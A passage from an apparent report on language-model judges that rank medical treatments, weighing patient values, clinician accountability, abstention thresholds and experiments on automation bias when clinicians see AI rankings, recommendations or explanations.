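Passing the first 100 cases to a person removes 40 wrong verdicts, or one for every 2.5 cases reviewed. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 removes 30 more but adds 300 cases to review, or ten for each wrong verdict. The right threshold depends on how much time clinicians have and how much harm a wrong verdict could do. The hospital should also check its chosen threshold on new cases, because with 12 errors in 400 verdicts, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%.

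Kohli's jury shows the same trade-off with real data. Its majority was wrong on 28% of all items. All nine judges agreed on 32% of items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Abstaining on the items where they disagreed would cut the error rate by two-thirds, but 9.1% is still high, because a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges would almost never be wrong.

Abstention helps only if the judge abstains on the right cases. In one layout tested by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrote an analysis before each comparison and had to name a winner. It reversed its verdict on 34.5% of comparisons when the summaries swapped places. Allowing it to answer "equal" cut reversals to 7.8% of comparisons, but the share with a consistent winner fell from 65.5% to 13.2%. When it still named a winner in both orders, it reversed its verdict 37% of the time, slightly more than before. It abstained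 more often but was no better at identifying unstable verdicts. In the other seven combinations of judge and layout, the remaining verdicts did become more stable.

A confidence threshold also lets through mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence. In the example above, 12 wrong verdicts remain at a threshold of 0.95. If several of them involve frail patients for whom the judge ranked surgery first, sending every frail patient to a clinician will do more good than raising the threshold to 0.97.

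## Reasons to leave the final decision to a person

A confidence threshold sends a clinician only the cases in which the judge's confidence is low. In the arrangement described here, the prostate doctor and her patient make the final decision in every case, even when the judge's confidence is high and its scores are accurate. That takes time, and if the judge is better at the task than they are, it may also lead to worse health outcomes. The reasons for doing it are the patient's values, facts missing from the record, the need for someone to be accountable for the choice, and the chance to catch errors, though some of these reasons justify less than they seem to.

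### The patient's values

In the ProtecT trial, surgery prevented the cancer from spreading in about 5 men in 100, compared with monitoring. It also left about 11 more men in 100 using pads for urinary leakage, taking the middle of the reported ranges. That is a little over two more men using pads for each man whose cancer didn't spread because of surgery. A bigger trial would make this ratio more precise, but it couldn't settle whether the benefit is worth the leakage. Ranking the treatments requires a judgment on that question, so the decision should belong to the man who has to live with the result.

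Letting a model choose based on a patient's stated values assumes that he knows in advance how much weight to give each outcome. Those weights should be his, and software can apply them more consistently than a tired doctor can. But he has probably never lived with leakage or with a cancer that might spread, and he may find out how much he minds each only when his answers put surgery first and he is dismayed. If he can then reject the result and revise his answers, he still makes the final decision, with the model's help. Otherwise, the model has committed him to a treatment based on answers he would have taken back.

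*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) describes two proposals for software that would predict what patients want when they can't speak for themselves. The first relies on population data, and critics objected that relying on statistics about other people doesn't respect the individual. The second, called P4, would draw on the patient's own earlier treatment decisions. Either might improve on a relative's guess. But the prostate patient can speak for himself, and even a correct prediction of what he would choose is not his consent.

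#### Models and patient autonomy

Mugu and colleagues also tested whether models identify when a decision belongs to the patient. They put together 44 invented yes-or-no cases on subjects such as consent, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a previous heart attack refuses help from an ambulance crew. He is distressed but fully oriented, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital. They compared three models' answers with the majority view of five physicians, then changed the prompts to bring the answers closer to that view.

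| Model | Matched the panel before | Kappa before | Matched the panel after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

At first, the models agreed with one another almost as much as the physicians did (kappa 0.73 versus 0.77), so their answers were not random, and they seem to have shared an approach that differed from the panel's.

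In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini said yes, because the operation was in her best interest. Its answer addressed the medical benefit but overlooked whose decision it was. When the researchers instead asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini said no, because her guardian had to consent. But the new wording points to the answer, and a doctor who knows to ask about consent has little need for a model to raise it.

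The higher kappas are also a poor guide to agreement on new cases. The researchers kept changing the prompts until they could remove no more disagreements, and they appear to have measured the final agreement on the same 44 cases. The models date from 2024, and current ones may not need the revised prompts. The study is a good reason to test a judge on questions of consent, but it is weak evidence of how today's judges would perform.

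### What the record leaves out

Clinicians also know things that no one has written down. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed seven intensive-care nurses and resident doctors at a hospital in Bristol. One doctor said that staff have to see a patient at the bedside before deciding whether he can leave intensive care. A patient with delirium, for example, may need constant attention to stay safe, which is hard to capture in data. The clinicians also considered whether a ward had a suitable bed and whether specialist teams would be available at the weekend. A judge that read only the patient's chart could rank discharge first on a Friday afternoon even if no suitable ward had room.

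But much of this information could go into the prompt. If the prostate patient cares for his wife and can't manage weeks of radiotherapy visits, the doctor can type that in before the judge scores practical burden. So this is partly an argument for giving the judge better input. People overlook recorded facts too. The Bristol clinicians said they sometimes miss a drug or an abnormal blood test until a colleague points it out, and the tumour-board specialist overlooked his patient's earlier radiation.

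Software is also starting to use some of what clinicians observe at the bedside. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a team building software that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Norwegian clinicians who screen for the condition described their skill as a "gut feeling" that comes from watching the child. As models receive more of what clinicians see, this reason for keeping the decision with a person gets weaker.

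The case for leaving the final decision to a person is strongest when no one thinks to enter a relevant fact until the ranking looks wrong. A doctor who disagrees with a ranking can ask herself what she knows that the model wasn't given. If she can name a fact, she can add it and run the scores again. If she can't, she may be weighing the outcomes or interpreting the evidence differently from the model. An impression she can't put into words might still be useful, but she can't easily distinguish it from habit.

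### Someone to answer for the choice

If surgery leaves the man incontinent, he can ask the doctor why she chose it. She can give her reasons, admit a mistake and treat the next patient differently. Apart from her legal duties, she can also be held to account by her colleagues. A model can produce an explanation, but it can't lose a medical licence and doesn't have to face the patient.

A hospital could accept responsibility for a language model judge's decisions without having a person make each one, as hospitals already do for laboratory machines whose individual readings no doctor checks. But it would struggle to explain to a patient why surgery was right for him, because the explanation has to include what he wanted.

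A doctor who approves forty rankings in an afternoon is responsible for all of them on paper but might be unable to explain any. If she only signs, the patient gains someone to blame and little else. Responsibility is a good reason to involve a doctor only if she understands the choice well enough to defend it, which takes time and access to the separate scores.

#### Guardrailed AMIE

Google researchers designed a version of their medical chatbot, AMIE, that keeps this responsibility with a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews patients but may not advise them.

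The system first takes a full history, then draws up a provisional list of diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises the conversation and lets the patient correct the summary. A second agent checks each reply before sending and can remove individual advice, which includes diagnoses as well as treatments, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes tailored to the patient.

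After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the transcript and can edit them. The patient receives the advice only if the physician approves it. Otherwise, the physician can arrange a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested guardrailed AMIE on 60 simulated cases, with actors playing the patients by text chat. They compared it with a group of early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both working under the same rule. More experienced physicians reviewed the work of all three. Guardrailed AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the reviews of its work led to better decisions.

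Since every group followed the rule, comparing them can't show whether the rule helps patients. The clinicians were also working in an unfamiliar way, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of interview.

The design withholds advice from the patient but gives the physician a recommendation, in the form of a finished plan, when she opens each case. She then has to notice anything the plan leaves out. In one real output that the researchers reproduce, the note didn't mention that the patient might need to be hospitalized. To leave more of the choice with the physician, the system could give her several plans scored on separate criteria and draft the message only after she chooses one.

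### Making doubt visible

If a model answers only "surveillance", the doctor can't tell whether surgery came close. If she sees that surveillance scored 6.8 and surgery 6.7, she knows that a small correction could reverse the order, and she can examine those scores more closely. A ranking without scores also leaves out the size of the gap, which is a reason to show the scores as well.

It also assumes that the scores of the runners-up are reliable. A study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. They gave 21 models the details of 29 cases in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis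 but did worse at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A judge that scores a doctor's list doesn't have to think of the alternatives, but a model that is good at finding the best answer isn't necessarily good at assessing the others, so a hospital should check the lower scores separately.

Even if the scores are reliable, this argument doesn't require a person to decide every case, because software could send near-ties to the doctor and act on clear results without the doctor. The argument also depends on people noticing the errors that scores reveal, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.

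### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposes dropping the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), he imagines two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller argues that most decision software works like Bluster, and that for important decisions it should work like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

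For the prostate patient, such a system might produce the table below. It uses the ProtecT figures, with the trial's older form of monitoring as a proxy for surveillance. The options are listed alphabetically, not by merit.

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Cancer spread in 5.0%; fewest men using pads (3–8%) | Most faecal leakage (12%) |
| Surgery | Cancer spread in 4.7% | Most men using pads (18–24%); fewest with sufficient erections (18%) |
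| Surveillance | Most men with sufficient erections (30%) | Cancer spread in 9.4% |

A ranking built from the same figures would also identify a top option. Miller counts ranked lists as a form of recommendation, and he warns that even showing a probability for each option could focus people's attention on the most likely one. Evaluative AI also lets the doctor choose which option to examine, and it gives her evidence against the one she favours, which software that justifies its own answer rarely does. A rubric's separate scores for each criterion are already close to what Miller wants. The doctor could turn her ranking into something like evaluative AI by hiding the totals and asking for the evidence for and against each score.

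Miller bases the idea on research into how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. He also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. That is much weaker evidence, because people can say they prefer Prudence without making the effort to use her.

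Miller accepts that evaluative AI makes people work harder and that they may ignore its evidence, as they ignore other explanations. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to think. He also acknowledges, in his comparison of the approaches, that it does not help patients work out their values. The table shows the patient what he would be trading, but he still has to decide whether to make the trade.

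#### Testing the idea

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested evaluative AI on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price band but no prediction. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

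| | Saw the prediction | Saw evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |

The people who saw evidence for every option made slightly better judgements overall and took about as long. Some also noticed when two price bands had similar support, which the people who saw only the prediction could not see. But the people who saw all the evidence tended to follow it when it was misleading, and for one house they all chose the wrong band.

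The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Showing evidence for every option prevented at most 20.6 errors per 100 wrong predictions and added 6.6 per 100 correct ones. If people kept behaving this way, showing the evidence would reduce errors overall only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time. People might well behave differently with a better model, and doctors might differ from the public. Still, the calculation shows how withholding a recommendation can do harm when the recommendation is usually right.

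In the Norwegian hospital, Sporsem and colleagues found that clinicians came to trust the cerebral palsy software once they could compare its predictions with their own assessments. A simple graph helped them more than technical explanations of how the model worked. The study covered only nine infants, and the team could show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. It therefore can't show whether the software would have improved a decision.

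### A ranking as a choice in disguise

The intensive-care clinicians in Bristol also disliked the idea of software that gives instructions. One doctor told Clark and colleagues about feeling "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system". The group thought clinicians would accept a recommendation more readily if the software presented it as "options available to you" than as "you should do this".

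The clinicians were comparing two ways of wording the same recommendation, so their preference does not show that ranking is better than choosing. If the gentler wording makes people more likely to follow a recommendation, a list of options could influence a doctor more than an order would. The study was also small, included no consultants (the most senior hospital doctors), and recorded what people said they would prefer rather than what they did.

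This leads to a serious objection to the arrangement. An overall ranking depends on weights, and as the scoring example showed, changing them can reverse the order. If no one has written the weights down and the doctor accepts the top option nine times out of ten, the weights determine most of her patients' treatments. The hospital has in effect delegated the decision to the model, while its records show that a doctor made it. Openly automating the choice might be safer, because patients and regulators would then have a reason to examine the weights.

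A doctor's own advice has hidden weights too. A surgeon who recommends surgery may care more about removing the cancer than the patient does, without realising it. But a patient can go to another doctor with different views, whereas one judge could apply the same unstated weights to every patient in the hospital. The doctor can reduce this problem considerably by showing the patient the scores on each criterion, ranking the treatments with weights the patient has agreed to, and explaining which changes would put another treatment first. Showing only the overall order doesn't help, because the patient still can't see the weights behind it.

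Even then, whoever draws up the list has already narrowed the choice. One of the Bristol doctors worried about being offered three options when there was a fourth, because "now I'm just thinking about those three options". Evaluative AI has the same problem. In Miller's example of a tool for diagnosing skin conditions, the software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses and makes the other four less prominent. The prostate doctor can guard against this by writing her own list of treatments before she looks at the judge's output.

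### When the model is more accurate

The objections so far are based on the premise that people should decide, and concern whether they really do. A stronger objection is that if models make better choices, leaving the decision to people harms some patients.

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and check one another's reasoning. In each simulated case, it asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

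*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the hard set contained 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that physicians without reference materials got 22% right. The article also relays TechCrunch's criticism that the physicians were generalists, while in hospitals specialists or teams handle cases this difficult. The gap would probably be smaller against those teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients.

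A gap that large would still make careless overruling harmful. Suppose the physicians had MAI-DxO's answer to each hard case and replaced it with their own in one case out of five, chosen at random. Accuracy would fall from 83% to about 74%. To improve on the system, they would have to be right more often than it is in the cases where they overrule it. Doctors can do that when they know a fact the system lacks, but more experience alone doesn't guarantee it.

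#### From diagnosis to treatment

Choosing a treatment involves a diagnosis, a prediction of what each option would do for this patient, and a judgement of how much each outcome matters. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, and each journal case has a known answer. A ranking of treatments for the wrong disease is worthless. Predictions can also be more or less accurate, though it is hard to check what would have happened on a treatment the patient didn't have. The judgement of how much each outcome matters has no correct answer apart from what the patient wants.

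The Microsoft result therefore matters a great deal for some decisions and very little for others. Nearly everyone with bacterial meningitis would want antibiotics at once, so the diagnosis is nearly enough to decide the treatment, and missing it could kill the patient. The prostate patient already has his diagnosis, and his choice depends partly on how he feels about urinary leakage. Even a system that diagnosed every hard case in the journal correctly would have to learn that from him.

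Models have also done well in tests of how to manage patients once a diagnosis is in view. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, comes with a table of studies, three of which also tested physicians who had a model's help:

| Task and model | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
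| Top ten possible diagnoses, 302 cases (PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Management, five cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

The difference between the last two columns roughly estimates how much the score drops when a physician gives the final answer. It was 16 points in the first study and 7.4 in the second, but only 0.7 in the third, the one closest to choosing a treatment. That is encouraging for the prostate doctor, although the study used only five cases and an old model. The drop could be larger with newer models. On management tasks, OpenAI's o1 scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. In another study, 95% of a Google system's plans for a patient's first visit were appropriate, compared with 72% of physicians' plans. The table gives no results for physicians using either system, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if a person made the final decision.

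Most of these studies used written cases or actors, and a score for good management depends partly on someone's view of which outcomes matter. A model with a good average score can also still give dangerous advice. The same comment cites a benchmark of 100 real consultations in which 31 models gave recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. This is a reason to check a model's advice, but it doesn't show that doctors are safer, because the comment gives no equivalent rate for them.

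A hospital could identify where a human decision matters most by rerunning the ranking with every set of weights that a reasonable patient might hold. For the prostate patient, the top treatment would change, so he and his doctor have a choice to make. If one treatment ranks first under every set of weights, the patient's values give little reason to overrule the judge, and the doctor should do so only if she has information the judge lacks or has found an error in its scores. A patient who is able to decide can still refuse the treatment.

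## What clinicians do when shown a ranking or a recommendation

A doctor who makes the final decision protects her patient from a bad ranking only if she departs from it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes that less likely. Researchers have tested clinicians for this bias in experiments, mostly with written cases and mostly on diagnosis. None had a judge score a patient's treatments against a rubric, so they provide only indirect evidence for the prostate doctor's case.

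### Following wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The group with flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

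The averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, a gap of 14 points across all six cases means a gap of about 28 points on the other three. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice; according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

However, every physician in the trial had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether lower scores came from physicians being misled or from their missing out on help. A physician who ignored all six recommendations would also have scored lower than colleagues who received six good ones.

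*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared how clinicians performed alone and with a model's predictions. The study asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to diagnose and treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, separately or together, so the model gave a prediction for each condition. The clinicians worked through three cases alone and then six with the model. For 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10%, clinicians diagnosed the condition correctly 66% of the time alone and 56% of the time after seeing the prediction.

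Wrong output makes clinicians less accurate than they would be without it. The loss was greater among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (21 points) than among physicians (6 points). But clinicians who always copied the model would have been right only 10% of the time, so they must have overruled it in at least 46% of these judgments.

People may not notice when a model has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) followed 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, and the students didn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. A hospital therefore can't find out whether its model misleads doctors just by asking them.

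### Hiding unreliable output

If wrong output does harm, the obvious remedy is to withhold it, as an abstaining judge does. Jabbour and colleagues also tested this by having the software replace the bad predictions with the message "the model defers to you" for about half of the clinicians.

| On conditions the model mostly got wrong | Clinicians alone | Saw the prediction | Told that the model deferred |
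|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Accuracy recovered almost completely, but the clinicians raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease than when they worked alone. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the 35% relative rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

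Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had passed a check on what deferral meant. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If a judge withheld its score for surgery but showed the scores for radiotherapy and surveillance, the doctor might give surgery less thought for no good reason. Withholding the whole ranking could avoid this. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with wildlife photographs in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong output.

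These results also affect the choice of a confidence threshold, because counting how many errors a threshold removes assumes that the person who takes over decides as they would have without the judge. That wasn't quite true here. The test also favored the software, because the researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions it should hide.

### Showing a warning

A hospital could instead show doubtful output with a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The design partly resembled that of the Pakistani trial, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average from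 three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the most direct evidence that changing the display can reduce automation bias, and the change costs little. But planted errors are probably easier for a jury to catch than natural ones. The researchers inserted these errors without using the three rating models, whereas models often make the same mistakes as each other, as those in Kohli's jury did. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

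### Good advice that doctors underuse

Doctors can also err by giving a model too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

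The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, while seeing the patient's clinical history did. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, which they describe with a model of how people update their beliefs. In terms of odds, it amounts to:

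reported odds of disease = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and her own reading (*d*), and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading (*b* < *d*). They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

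An invented example shows how the mistakes combine. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1, or 67%. Taken by itself, the AI's output would multiply the odds by 4. But the output is based largely on the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. Suppose she discounts the AI, with *b* at 0.5, but treats it as independent. She then multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, and arrives at 4 to 1, or 80%, which is too high even though she discounted the AI.

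The prostate doctor could make the same mistake, because she and the judge work from the same record. If both favor surgery because the record omits a heart condition, their agreement is weak evidence that surgery is best. Their agreement is stronger evidence when the judge supports her choice with a reason she hadn't considered.

This finding is compatible with automation bias, because a person can follow bad advice too often and good advice too rarely. Changing how much doctors trust the model overall would fix only one of these problems, so they need a way to tell good advice from bad. The setting may also matter, since the radiologists saw only probabilities, while the physicians in Pakistan could read a chatbot's diagnosis and reasoning.

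Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That may be right for an X-ray, but it works less well for the prostate patient, whose preferences neither the AI nor an unaided doctor can supply. Still, the finding suggests letting the judge alone score the criteria on which it has proved more accurate, while the doctor and patient focus on the weights.

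### A recommendation or only the evidence

Evaluative AI would avoid bad recommendations by giving none. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers who treat injured patients. Each worked through 12 simulated cases, based on real injured children, and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each case, they heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 more seconds to finish.

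In some cases, the clinicians had no support. In others, a display collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. In the rest, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Ratio of the odds of a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone v no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
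| Information and recommendation v no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendation v information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the second result is statistically significant. The interval for information alone runs from moderately lower odds to nearly double the odds, so the experiment doesn't show that information alone fails to help. It also doesn't show that adding a recommendation is better than giving information alone.

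The timing of the answers casts some doubt on how much the recommendations contributed. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the provider had answered and moved on before it appeared. Providers who had already chosen an answer when they saw a conflicting recommendation usually kept their answer. When their answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, they switched 15 times and didn't switch 51 times. When their answer was correct and the recommendation was wrong, they switched 2 times and didn't switch 29 times.

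When providers settled on an answer before the end of the report, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55–56% of the time in the others. The recommendations can't have caused the difference directly, because they had not yet appeared. Part of the gap arises because this group excludes anyone who later corrected a wrong answer, and the rest may be chance.

Eighteen providers said they had considered the recommendations, and one emergency physician valued even a wrong one "because it forces me to stop and think". Twelve ignored them, some because they didn't know how the system had been trained. Several worried that overruling the system could cause distrust in the team or legal trouble, and a trainee surgeon expected to find it harder to disagree. A junior doctor may therefore be less free in practice to depart from a ranking than hospital policy allows.

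### A single answer, a ranked list or an explanation

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a ranking. It gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

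| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Stepwise reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list did worst on both measures. In 3 of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. A list should have helped most in these cases, but the radiologists mostly stayed with the first item. The argument for showing doctors HCC-STAR's top three liver-cancer treatments depended on doctors looking past a wrong first choice to find the acceptable one.

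Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses gives a false sense of completeness, so readers stop thinking of others. They also point out that the list included less reasoning for each diagnosis, which left the radiologists with less to check. This is another reason to show a judge's reasons and separate scores along with its ranking.

The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning also received better advice. Their advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the analysis included only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The figures for following wrong answers come from four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats. Some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without help.

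Earlier evidence also shows that doctors tend to adopt diagnoses from a list they are shown. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a Japanese trial, physicians had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and one group also saw an AI's top ten diagnoses. A later analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), found that this group gave more diagnoses identical to the AI's. Senior physicians and those who distrusted the AI were more reluctant to adopt its suggestions.

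Some evidence from another specialty, dermatology, suggests that explanations help clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately when the AI explained its predictions than when it gave the predictions alone. The size of the improvement did not depend on the dermatologists' experience.

Patients may react differently from clinicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, the explanations help laypeople on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Primary care physicians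 kept their accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Doctors should check the judge's reasons before showing them to a patient, because the patient is less able to spot a persuasive mistake.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

Columbia DBMI also reports that the physicians in the study deferred to the AI more when its answer came first, particularly if it included an explanation. This supports asking doctors to commit to a view before they see the ranking.

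Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found that clinicians can also do better when they see the AI's analysis first. They gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote their own answers first and could then revise them. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% with the AI first and 82% with it second, and the difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

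The AI alone scored nearly 90% in this trial, so deferring to it usually helped. With a weaker model, or on cases where the model is wrong, deferring would do harm. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had to decide first accepted fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. Asking for the doctor's view first therefore protects against a model's mistakes, but it also makes doctors less likely to accept its correct recommendations.

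Writing down a first answer also leaves a record of what the AI changed. Among clinicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital can't count either kind of change if it never asks for a first answer.

The judge should not see the doctor's first answer, just as it should not see colleagues' decisions in the patient's record. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it wrote its list first. The prompt said to ignore the clinician's answers, but the model did not always do so.

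#### Unranked lists

An unranked list might remind doctors of options without telling them which to prefer. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, showed family physicians in England an alphabetical list of 18 or 23 diagnoses after the physicians had named their own diagnosis. In the first of three experiments, the 194 physicians then received more information about the patient and could change their diagnosis. They did so in 50.0% of cases with the list and 46.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the experiments, the lists had no clear and consistent effect.

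The physicians' confidence mattered more. Those who were surer of their first diagnosis looked for less information and changed their minds less often. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that a list might make this worse, because a physician who finds her own diagnosis on it may take that as confirmation.

However, they also cite three earlier studies in which suggestions at the very start of a consultation improved accuracy. This may be because an early list supplies options the doctor would have missed, while a late one competes with a view she already holds. For the prostate patient, this suggests giving the doctor an unranked list of treatments early, so that she doesn't overlook brachytherapy, and showing her the scores and ranking only after she has written down her own view. None of these experiments tested that combination, or compared listing the same options by merit with listing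 them alphabetically.

### Prediction sets

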